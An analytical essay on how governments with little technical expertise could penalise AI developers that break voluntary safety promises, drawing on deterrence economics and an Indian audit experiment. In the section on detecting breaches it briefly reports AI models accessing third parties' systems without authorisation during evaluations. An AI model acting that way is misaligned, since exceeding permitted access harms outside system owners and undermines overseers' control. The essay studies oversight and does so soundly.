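# Penalties for Broken AI Safety Promises When Regulators Lack Technical Expertise

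## What AI companies have promised and what regulators can check

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes about its own conduct without being legally required to. Since 2023, companies that build advanced AI have made many of these commitments. They have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft, hire outside auditors, and in some cases stop building a model whose risks they cannot contain. Hardly any of these promises came with a penalty for breaking them.

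A government could attach a penalty to a company's promise, but someone must first decide whether the company broke that promise. That often takes people who can examine a large AI model and judge whether its developer's claims about it are true. Technical capacity, a regulator's ability to make that judgment itself, is scarce even in rich countries. It is scarcer in low-capacity states, whose regulators lack the staff, money, expertise or independence to apply their ordinary rules reliably. The promises that matter most come from frontier labs, the companies that develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability, which employ far more of the relevant experts than any government does.

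Lawyers class such promises as soft law, meaning codes, pledges and standards that set expectations but that no court will enforce directly. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that soft law can appeal to governments because it lets companies try different ways of reaching a goal and lets countries with different legal systems align their approaches. They add that it fails when a company declines to sign, signs and does nothing, carries out only part of what it signed, or acts in a way that no outsider can confirm.

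Weak enforcement was normal in this field before the current promises. *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 survey by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, collected 634 AI codes, guidelines and similar programmes dating from 2019 or earlier. Only about 30 percent publicly mentioned any enforcement mechanism. That figure doesn't cover the commitments described below, which all came later. It probably also overstates how much enforcement took place, because some of the mechanisms may never have been used.

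### The promises, from 2023 to 2026

President Joe Biden's White House secured the first large set of promises. Seven companies signed in July 2023 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Inflection). Eight more signed that September (IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce, Adobe, Palantir, Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

Each company made eight commitments. For product safety, it promised to have staff and outsiders attack its models to find dangerous behaviour, which is called red-teaming, and to share information about risks with other companies and governments. For security, it promised to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that in effect are the model, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments, on public trust, are to mark AI-generated content, publish reports on what models can and cannot do, research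 societal risks, and work on problems such as climate change.

The promises set no consequence for a breach. Wang and colleagues note that nobody created a mechanism to monitor what the companies did, and the administration said only that it would "remind these companies of their responsibilities" and take unspecified "decisive action". In July the promises covered models more powerful than any then released, but in September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A regulator who wanted to establish a breach would first have had to determine which models the promises covered. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the companies' commitments stayed in place.

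The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at an intergovernmental summit in Seoul. The sixteen initial signatories were a more international group. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, IBM, Cohere, Inflection, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Zhipu of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would name the thresholds at which a model's severe risks become intolerable unless reduced. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

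This promise is stronger than any in the 2023 set, but each company largely decides what it requires, because the company chooses the thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. The Seoul text provides for some public reporting but no penalty.

Some companies had such frameworks already. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in the same month as the Seoul summit. The frameworks differ in detail, but all are conditional. The company tests a model for a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and if the model has that ability, the company must put specified safeguards in place before going further. No one else signs a framework, and the company that wrote it can change it. Some companies have since loosened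 theirs. A few statutes now bind developers to the frameworks they publish, but otherwise the company's own management or board decides what happens after a breach.

The latest American promise dates from 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump and six companies signed a short document with two names. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The second title has the better claim to be official because the president issued the text under it. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind.

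The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the December announcements list as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed in 2023, are absent. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, and that keep it from hacking into outside systems;
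- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same assessment from outside;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. According to its text, laws or regulations might eventually make sense, but it is unclear how much weight to give this. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the reference vague. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks spoke as though the companies had already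 accepted their responsibility.

A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for follow-up, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has no statutory authority. Its first official meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. That week its leaders warned AI companies, without stating a penalty, that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate fixes or a failure to take responsibility. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules.

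On 3 December the task force and the six companies set deadlines for the September promises, listed in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee that reviews compliance. The 31 December deadline also covers roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

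The pledges remain voluntary, and the White House said the companies "will aim" to meet them, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding, which seems the wrong word. He adds that nobody knows what repercussions, if any, would follow a missed deadline. Auditors have no set date by which they must finish, and the parties did not settle which "critical areas" of model behaviour the new controls should monitor. The value of an audit's findings also depends on who chooses and pays the auditor.

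Still, the December list is easier to check than most of the earlier promises. A clerk can establish whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December, but it takes an engineer to judge whether the company's controls work. If a government wanted a trigger, meaning a fact that allows or requires a penalty once it is established, the dated items would be far easier to use, although they show much less about safety.

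In the same week, several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, signed the Dumfries House Principles in Britain. The principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles III had called two months earlier at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that runs conferences on British-American relations, drafted them. Under the ten principles, developers will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", keep humans in control, and protect the environment. LaCasse finds it unclear whether the principles are binding and mentions no penalty. Principles this general would be hard to enforce in any case, since a company and its critics could draw opposite conclusions about honesty from the same model.

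### How the 2023 promises fared

Wang and colleagues checked the 2023 commitments by dividing the eight of them into 30 indicators, two to seven per commitment, each a verbatim excerpt from the White House text. The seventh commitment, on societal risks, has four indicators, which cover whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. For each of the 16 companies and each indicator, the researchers searched the company's own publications up to the end of 2024, partly by hand and partly with an AI search tool. They gave one point if they found enough documentation to show that the company had done what the indicator described and zero if they did not, for a total of 480 scores.

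The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The six highest scorers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) all scored at least 60 percent and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Early signatories also tended to score higher than late ones. These results don't establish that signing early or joining the forum made companies behave better. The high scorers are the largest developers, with the most staff to write reports and the most reason to write them, and the study could not show what any company would have done without signing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they ask that future commitments require companies to disclose whether they changed anything as a result.

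Companies scored far lower on model weight security than on any other commitment, averaging 17 percent. Three indicators cover this commitment: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Together, the sixteen companies earned about eight of a possible 48 points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all of these, and the other eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

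A company could score zero on the commitment to secure model weights for several reasons. Its security may be weak, which would be alarming because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. It may have excellent security but prefer not to describe it to potential thieves. Or it may have few weights worth stealing, since some signatories largely do not develop their own models. The researchers consider the commitment a poor fit for those signatories.

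The problem extends beyond this item because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that kept the other seven without saying so would score badly despite breaking no promise. Wang and colleagues accept this, but defend their method on the grounds that the commitments were public and high-profile and that the companies had spoken in favour of transparency.

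Public evidence can also miss a breach. The researchers left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and relied on what companies chose to disclose. This was fair in that each company controlled its own score, but a company could publish a favourable account of its red-teaming, earn the points, and then cut testing short on the next model without losing any. Yes-or-no scoring also gives a thorough programme and a barely adequate one the same single point. The 53 percent is therefore best read as a measure of how much companies had documented by the end of 2024, and would be a weak basis for a fine. For the next round, the researchers recommend specifying what evidence would count as fulfilment, tailoring commitments to what each company does, and publishing accounts of implementation, such as a report six months after signing.

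### Seeing a breach, proving it, and making the penalty stick

A regulator that lacks capacity can fail at three separate points, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

A regulator has to learn that a breach happened, and at present that depends heavily on the companies. Mascellino recounts that the accord's language about models hacking into other systems followed disclosures by its signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into third parties' systems without authorisation during evaluations, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. What companies do not announce tends to come out by accident or through insiders. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times*, not an inspector, reported from internal emails that OpenAI had gone ahead without adequate security checks, despite staff concerns, months before a widely publicised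 hack by its models. The task force plans a reporting system that would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), but this system would also rely on companies to report.

To prove a breach, the regulator must show, to a standard that a court or tribunal accepts, that what happened broke the promise. For example, the accord says that companies should ensure that their models do not access systems in unintended ways. Suppose a model does so during a test because an engineer misconfigured the network. One reading is that any intrusion breaks the promise. The company will answer that it promised reasonable controls, had them, and suffered an accident. To settle the matter, somebody has to read the logs, work out why the model accessed the system, and say what a competent developer would have done. Duball quotes Trump telling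 reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". He was defending self-policing, but the difficulty is at least as good a reason to hire people who can do this work. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is meant to evaluate models, yet the White House gave it no role in a recent AI order, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. An expert interviewed there argued that frontier labs have commercial reasons to advertise what their models can do, and that the government needs the capacity to evaluate the models for itself.

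To enforce a penalty, a regulator also needs the legal power to impose it, money to defend it on appeal, enough independence to resist pressure from ministers, and access to something the company would mind losing. Hiring more engineers doesn't make up for lacking these. Even with a hundred machine-learning specialists, the Super Intelligence Force would have no statute under which to fine anyone. Small countries often face a more basic obstacle, because a frontier lab may serve their citizens over the internet without having an office, staff or assets there.

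The bodies that now oversee AI differ widely in their technical capacity and their power to penalise developers. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025 and more than a hundred technical staff, which gives it considerable ability to examine and understand these models, but it has no power to penalise a developer. The European Union's AI Office, with a little over 125 staff in 2025, has fewer specialists for a wider range of duties, but the European Commission has statutory power to fine the developers of general-purpose models. India is weak in both respects. In 2024 its government approved 103.7 billion rupees for a five-year national AI programme, of which 204.6 million was for "safe and trusted AI", the part that supports the country's AI Safety Institute. That is roughly $2.5 million, or 0.2 percent of the total, and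 less than a thirtieth of the British institute's budget for one year.

These figures are one or two years old, and budgets in this field change quickly, but the gap is too wide for ordinary growth to close. India also has far more engineers to recruit from than most other low- and middle-income countries. Most governments can realistically choose only among penalties that don't require a large technical staff.

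### Four tools

A company that breaks a safety promise could face four kinds of penalty. Procurement exclusion bars the company from selling to public bodies for a fixed time or until it meets a condition. A licence condition attaches a duty to the company's permission to operate, and the authority that granted the permission can suspend or withdraw it after a breach. A liability trigger is a legal rule that exposes the company to damages, fines or court orders if it breaks a commitment. Public naming means that an official or independent body publishes which companies met a standard and which did not, leaving any punishment to customers, investors and the press.

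## How a penalty deters, and what is lost when the regulator cannot see

A company tempted to break a promise can compare what the breach would earn with what it might cost. That cost depends on the size of the penalty and the likelihood of having to pay it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, built an economic theory of deterrence on this comparison. He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to benefit more from it than from other uses of their time and money. He meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and other white-collar violations as well as robbery, and later economists applied it to firms.

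A penalty deters an offender who is indifferent to risk when the expected penalty, meaning the chance of being penalized multiplied by the size of the penalty, exceeds the gain from the breach. A one-in-twenty chance of losing 2,000 therefore deters such an offender as well as a certain loss of 100.

Becker worked with a single probability, that of conviction. For a broken safety promise it helps to split that probability at the three points where a regulator can fail:

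expected penalty = size of penalty × chance of detection × chance of proof × chance of collection

Each chance applies only if the previous step succeeded. Other economists have made similar distinctions. Heyes (1994), writing about pollution control, noted that inspectors may miss a violation, or may find it but not get enough evidence for a penalty. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separated offenders who are never caught from those who cannot pay, because earlier writers had used the same terms for both.

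Suppose a company has promised to run certain safety tests before each release, and skipping them would be worth $100 million to it because the model would reach customers sooner. The regulator has a 20% chance of learning about the breach, a 50% chance of then proving it, and a 50% chance of then collecting the penalty. Together, these give a 5% chance that the company pays, so the penalty has to exceed $2 billion, or twenty times the gain, to deter the breach. Even a $500 million fine would have an expected cost of only $25 million, leaving the company $75 million ahead on average.

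Doubling any one of the three chances halves the penalty needed, to 1,000. A regulator that cannot afford engineers could therefore strengthen deterrence as much by doubling its chance of collecting a fine as by doubling its chance of detecting a violation. Detection has more room to improve, though, because a chance of 0.2 could in principle rise fivefold, while a chance of 0.5 can only double. If any of the three chances is zero, the expected penalty is also zero, so better detection alone would not help a body such as the Super Intelligence Force, which cannot fine anyone.

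### Why a bigger penalty is not enough

Detecting offenses costs money, while raising the penalty in a statute costs almost nothing. Becker reasoned that if offenders care only about the chance of being punished multiplied by the size of the penalty, a government can spend less on catching them, raise the penalty in proportion, and deter just as many. In the simplest version of his model, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous penalty. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and many poor countries in his own day, combined harsh punishments with low conviction rates. A state with no AI specialists has an obvious reason to try the same policy.

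One obstacle is that nobody can pay more than they have. Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person with $30,000 treats liability for $100,000 exactly like liability for $30,000. For the same reason, an electricity company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses and spend too little on its safety. Frontier labs have far more money than that, but a small state can usually collect only from what a lab holds or earns there. If that comes to 600, the expected penalty in the example can't exceed 30, whatever the statute allows. To deter the breach, the state would have to raise the combined chance from one in twenty to more than one in six.

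Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule than under strict liability. Suppose a developer with assets of 400 has a model with a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000, and precautions costing 30 would halve that chance. The precautions are worth taking because they prevent expected harm of 50. Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm however careful it was, so it expects to lose 40 without the precautions. With them, it expects to lose 20 on top of the 30 it spends, for a total of 50, so it doesn't take them. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer owes nothing, so it takes the precautions, spending 30 to avoid an expected loss of 40. But a negligence rule works only if the court can tell proper care from poor care, which for an advanced AI model takes expertise that a low-capacity state lacks.

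Shavell's remedies for limited assets often run into the same difficulty. A government can make companies buy liability insurance, but if insurers cannot observe how careful a company is, a fully insured company has less reason to take care than an uninsured one. Requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets avoids this, though Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that it may keep out some smaller firms that ought to be allowed to operate. The quality of direct safety rules depends on the regulator's ability to write them. For a state dealing with a foreign lab's thinly funded local subsidiary, the most promising of these remedies is probably to make the parent company liable as well, provided a court somewhere will enforce the judgment.

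Judges and juries may also refuse to convict when the punishment is very high, as Becker observed, crediting the economist Evsey Domar with stressing the point. English law in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries prescribed death for many lesser crimes, but the authorities seldom carried it out. In the example, suppose doubling the penalty to 4,000 makes judges demand so much more evidence that the chance of proof falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The expected penalty then stays at 100.

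A regulator that cannot assess a model will clear some guilty companies and punish some innocent ones. Punishing innocent companies is unfair, and it also weakens deterrence. As Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, a company compares the penalty it expects if it breaks its promise with the penalty it expects if it keeps it, and wrongful penalties narrow the gap. In their notation, a company commits the breach if its gain is at least ps(1 − q₀ − q₁), where p is the chance of an examination, s is the penalty, q₀ is the chance that the examiner clears a guilty company, and q₁ is the chance that the examiner blames an innocent one.

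Suppose the 0.2 in the example is the chance of an investigation, and investigators miss half of the real breaches and wrongly blame one in ten of the companies that kept their word. The state still collects half of its fines. A company that breaks its promise now has a 0.05 chance of paying, and a company that keeps it has a 0.01 chance. Only the difference between these chances deters, so the penalty has to exceed 2,500, at which point an honest company can expect to lose 25. If investigators wrongly blame three in ten, the penalty has to exceed 5,000, and the honest company's expected loss is 150, more than the breach would have earned. At five in ten, honest and dishonest companies are equally likely to be fined, so no penalty deters. Rasmusen (1995) treats false convictions as a separate social cost when setting penalties, which is another reason not to combine very large fines with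 poor investigators.

A larger penalty also makes hiding evidence more profitable. Most of the evidence about an AI company's testing is in records the company creates itself, and it can route those records through lawyers or never create them. Suppose these measures cost 20 and halve the chance of detection from 5% to 2.5%. They save the company 50 in expected fines if the penalty is 2,000, but only 10 if it is 400, which is less than they cost.

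### A discount for companies that report themselves

Kaplow and Shavell's main result suggests how a regulator can recover this evidence. The regulator can charge a company that reports its own breach a smaller penalty, set at or just under what the company would expect to pay if it kept quiet. They write this as r = ps. In the example, a silent company faces a one-in-twenty chance (p) of paying 2,000 (s), so a company that comes forward should pay 100 (r), a discount of 95 percent.

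In the model, the discount doesn't weaken deterrence, even though it looks far too generous. A company deciding whether to skip the tests still expects to lose 100, whether or not it later confesses. The regulator saves the cost of investigating every company that confesses, and it doesn't need an engineer to prove what the company has admitted. Early reports can also limit the damage. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a toxic spill, and the same would apply to stolen model weights.

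A more ordinary discount, such as halving the penalty, would fail because the company would face a certain loss of 1,000 if it confessed and an expected loss of only 100 if it stayed silent. Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small to make confession worthwhile. They also argued that the discount should shrink as evidence builds up. Once a newspaper has the internal emails and the chance of paying has risen to 0.5, a confession should cost 1,000.

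Even a well-designed discount for reporting works only if companies that stay silent might be caught. If they have no chance of being caught, only a penalty of zero will bring anyone forward. Kaplow and Shavell add that some companies will underestimate the chance, some will know it is unusually low for them, and others will not realise they have broken a rule. A report can also prompt lawsuits and drive away customers. If a company expects those to cost 60, and expects silence to cost 100, it will report only if the official penalty for doing so is below 40.

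Their treatment of error also has an awkward consequence. If the scheme works perfectly, every guilty company confesses, so the only companies the regulator punishes after an investigation are innocent. Few regulators would want to explain that in public, and it is another reason to keep the full penalty moderate where investigators are unreliable.

The American task force's planned early-warning system lacks this incentive, because without a stated penalty for silence there is no discount to offer.

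### Closer scrutiny of past offenders

The law often caps the fine well below the level the formula requires. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed a way around this, prompted by a puzzle in American pollution control. According to *Regulatory dealing*, a later paper on the puzzle, firms complied much of the time even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it observed, and the expected penalty for those it did pursue was small compared with the cost of complying.

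In Harrington's model the regulator sorts firms into two groups, which Gray and Shadbegian (2005) call cooperative and non-cooperative. It inspects the cooperative group rarely and the other group much more heavily. Garvie and Keeler note that a first offence in this model carries no fine. Instead, the offence moves the firm into the non-cooperative group, where monitoring is closer and an offence carries the maximum fine. The firm then has to earn its return to the cooperative group.

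Suppose complying costs a company 10 a year and the law caps the fine at 40. The regulator inspects trusted companies with probability 0.1 each year and distrusted companies with probability 0.2. A distrusted company that violates faces an expected fine of 8 but saves 10, so the fine alone would not make it comply. But a clean inspection restores trust, so a distrusted company that complies has a 0.2 chance each year of returning to the trusted group, where the expected fine for a violation is only 4. If the company values next year's money at 90 percent of this year's, that chance is worth about 5 to it, which is more than the net 2 it would gain by violating.

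The company complies while distrusted and violates while trusted, and in the long run it complies in one year out of three. If the regulator spread the same number of inspections evenly over all companies, each would face an expected fine of about 5 and none would ever comply. Inspecting distrusted companies more often therefore improves compliance without adding inspections, which is one reason for penalties that escalate with repeated offences. Compliance in one year out of three would still be a poor result for a promise to protect model weights, because a thief needs to copy them only once.

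The result also assumes that every inspection reveals whether the company has complied. If inspectors can't tell a serious safety test from a sham, a distrusted company can pass its inspection without complying and return to the trusted group, so the threat of inspection doesn't deter it. A regulator without technical staff could therefore use Harrington's approach only for duties that a clerk can check.

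Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, also objected to the theory itself. Harrington had assumed identical firms with known compliance costs, and Raymond showed that the result need not hold when those assumptions fail. The assumptions fit frontier AI badly, since the field consists of a few very different companies whose costs no regulator knows. *Regulatory dealing* gives another explanation for the original puzzle, in which the agency tolerates some violations to obtain better compliance elsewhere. To bargain this way, a regulator must know which violations it can safely overlook.

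### When expertise is not the only thing missing

The theory so far assumes an honest regulator and a government that carries out its threats. Laffont complained in *Regulation and Development* that the standard economics of regulation ignored the characteristics of developing countries, and he tried to correct this. *Toward a Theory of Regulation for Developing Countries* (Estache and Wren-Lewis, 2009) surveys his work and that of others, and *Regulation of Utilities in Developing Countries* (Wren-Lewis, 2010) gives a version of the survey with the mathematics included. This work is about water, electricity and telephone companies, so its lessons apply to AI only by analogy.

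In the basic model a company knows its own costs and the regulator doesn't. A company with low costs can pretend to have high ones and pocket the difference, which economists call an information rent. The regulator can offer a "high-powered" contract, such as a fixed price, under which the company keeps whatever it saves, or a "low-powered" one that reimburses much of the company's costs, so the company gains less by cutting them.

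A government with limited expertise has more reason to use the high-powered contract. If a company's accounts are too unreliable to audit, the government cannot measure its costs in order to reimburse them, so a fixed price is the only option. Similarly, a penalty for breaking a safety promise would depend on an outcome that anyone can verify, and the company would decide how to achieve it.

Capture, where a regulator serves the company it is supposed to control, favours smaller penalties. Wren-Lewis assumes that a regulator can hide evidence but cannot invent it, and that bribes lose some of their value because both sides have to conceal them. A company sure to be fined 2,000 would pay an official nearly that much to hide the evidence. If 40 percent of the bribe's value is lost in concealing it, the official gains up to 1,200 by keeping quiet, and the government would have to make honest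 reporting worth at least that much, which few poor states could do. A smaller penalty reduces the bribe, so a penalty that suits a state with honest but inexpert officials may be too large for one with corrupt officials.

The same conflict arises over how many regulators to have. A country with few specialists does best to pool them in one agency or share them with neighbouring countries. But two agencies collecting overlapping evidence would better prevent bribery, because there is little point in bribing one to hide what the other will report.

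A government may also fail to stick to its own rules. Wren-Lewis reports that governments and companies renegotiated more than 40 percent of Latin American infrastructure concessions outside telecoms between 1985 and 2000. Governments asked for most of the renegotiations, but companies started about a third. Sometimes a company ignores its terms. In Ghana the fixed-line telephone monopoly entered the mobile business although its terms explicitly prohibited this. In Tanzania, when the regulator tried to enforce regional mobile licences, the dominant operator disagreed and began to expand nationwide. A company that expects the government to give way will put the chance of paying a penalty close to zero, even if the law requires one.

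Wren-Lewis suggests that low-powered contracts are easier to sustain, and in the Latin American data fixed-price contracts, which are high-powered, did lead to more renegotiation. For penalties, this probably favours a modest fine that the government will collect over a ruinous one that it will waive. An independent regulator that sympathises with consumers more than ministers do might also hold out longer against a company. But Wren-Lewis studied 153 electricity distributors in 18 Latin American countries from 1995 to 2007 and found signs that creating an independent agency made firms more efficient where the agency was well governed and less efficient where it was not.

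For these reasons Wren-Lewis rejects a universal best practice, and that conclusion seems at least as sound for AI. The commitment problem is, if anything, worse, because a frontier lab can withdraw an online service from a small country in an afternoon, while an electricity company that leaves must abandon its power lines. Both the lab and the regulator know this when they discuss a fine.

### How companies depart from the model

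Companies don't always calculate this way. Gray and Shadbegian describe research outside economics that attributes unexpectedly high compliance to social norms and to corporate cultures that encourage it. Researchers who interviewed firms also studied how pressure from regulators and the public affected their decisions. A promise with a weak penalty can therefore still influence a company whose staff take it seriously, but a government can't count on that culture surviving a change of management or intense competition.

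Even people who respond to incentives respond unevenly. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested Harrington's model in a laboratory by moving participants between two groups with different chances of inspection and different fines. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicted, and assuming that people make imperfect decisions could explain the gap. Becker reports estimates for seven serious crimes in which the chance of conviction usually had a greater effect than the size of the punishment. If company executives react similarly, a one-in-two chance of losing 200 will deter them more than a one-in-twenty chance of losing 2,000, although the expected penalty is 100 in both cases. Becker's estimates come from crimes such as robbery and car theft, so they are only suggestive about executives.

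The people who decide to break a promise may also not be the ones who pay the fine. A manager who skips a test to meet a launch date gets credit for the launch, while the fine falls on shareholders, perhaps years later. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, note that schemes rewarding companies for reporting themselves often also protect the employees involved from individual punishment, and that schemes for employees to report are rare. A fine large enough to deter the company as a whole may therefore do little to deter the manager.

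## Detecting a breach without in-house experts

A regulator without engineers can still establish some breaches by itself, such as a company's failure to publish a promised document, meet a deadline, report an incident or let an inspector in. These are documentary triggers for a penalty. A technical trigger, such as an inadequate test or an unsafe model, requires someone to judge how good the company's work was. Of six typical AI commitments, three have documentary triggers and three have technical ones.

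| Commitment | Kind of trigger | How to establish a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by a set date | Documentary | Look for the document |
| Hire an outside auditor by a set date | Documentary | Ask for the signed contract |
| Report serious incidents within a set time | Documentary | Compare the date the company learned of the incident with the date it reported it |
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | Technical | Judge whether the tests would have found the ability |
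| Protect model weights from theft | Technical | Judge whether the defences would stop a capable thief |
| Hold back a model whose risks are intolerable | Technical | Judge how large the risks are |

The division isn't exact. A clerk can compare two dates only after somebody has revealed the incident, and may need help deciding whether it was serious. But a regulator doesn't need an engineer to conclude that a company has broken its promise to test if it cannot produce any test results.

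If a government penalised only documentary breaches, a company could avoid every penalty by publishing an empty framework, hiring a lenient auditor and filing its reports on time. The company would have a reason to move staff from testing to paperwork. The government would fine a careful company that filed late but not a careless one that filed on time. The three technical commitments also bear most directly on whether anyone gets hurt.

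Documents make later checks easier. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a law Illinois passed in July 2026 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. If an internal email later contradicts one of these summaries, a lawyer can see that without knowing how to test a model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That seems right for a first step, but a government that required only transparency still could not check the promises developers made.

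Refused access is probably the most useful documentary trigger, because a government can use it in place of a technical one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when a company denies an auditor access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do. A government could treat an unexplained refusal as a breach in itself. This only helps if someone competent is available to use the access, since a company could safely open its files to officials who cannot understand them.

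### The Gujarat audit experiment

An outside auditor examines a company's records and systems, questions its staff, and gives the regulator a finding to act on. Money is the most obvious threat to the auditor's honesty, because the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment on factory pollution that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

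In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited each plant in three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and smoke, and reported the results to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

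Plants hired their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and hardly reviewed them.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for the audits of 2009 and 2010:

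- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid every auditor 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to do the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
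- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the researchers also ran backchecks at plants still under the old system, which showed how inaccurate its audits were. For suspended particulate matter, the fine dust in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit, including 73 percent with readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The backchecks found that 59 percent of plants exceeded the limit and only 19 percent were in that range. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

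The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent, but auditors still placed 39 percent of dust readings just below the limit, while backchecks put 14 percent there. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, a fall of 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the fall also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings nearly halves the effect, although Duflo and colleagues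 give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts in pollution. This fits how the regulator penalised violations. When its own inspectors found pollution between 1 and 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10 percent of cases. It did so in more than 70 percent of cases when pollution exceeded ten times the limit. Honest audits changed behaviour where the regulator was already willing, and likely, to impose a serious penalty.

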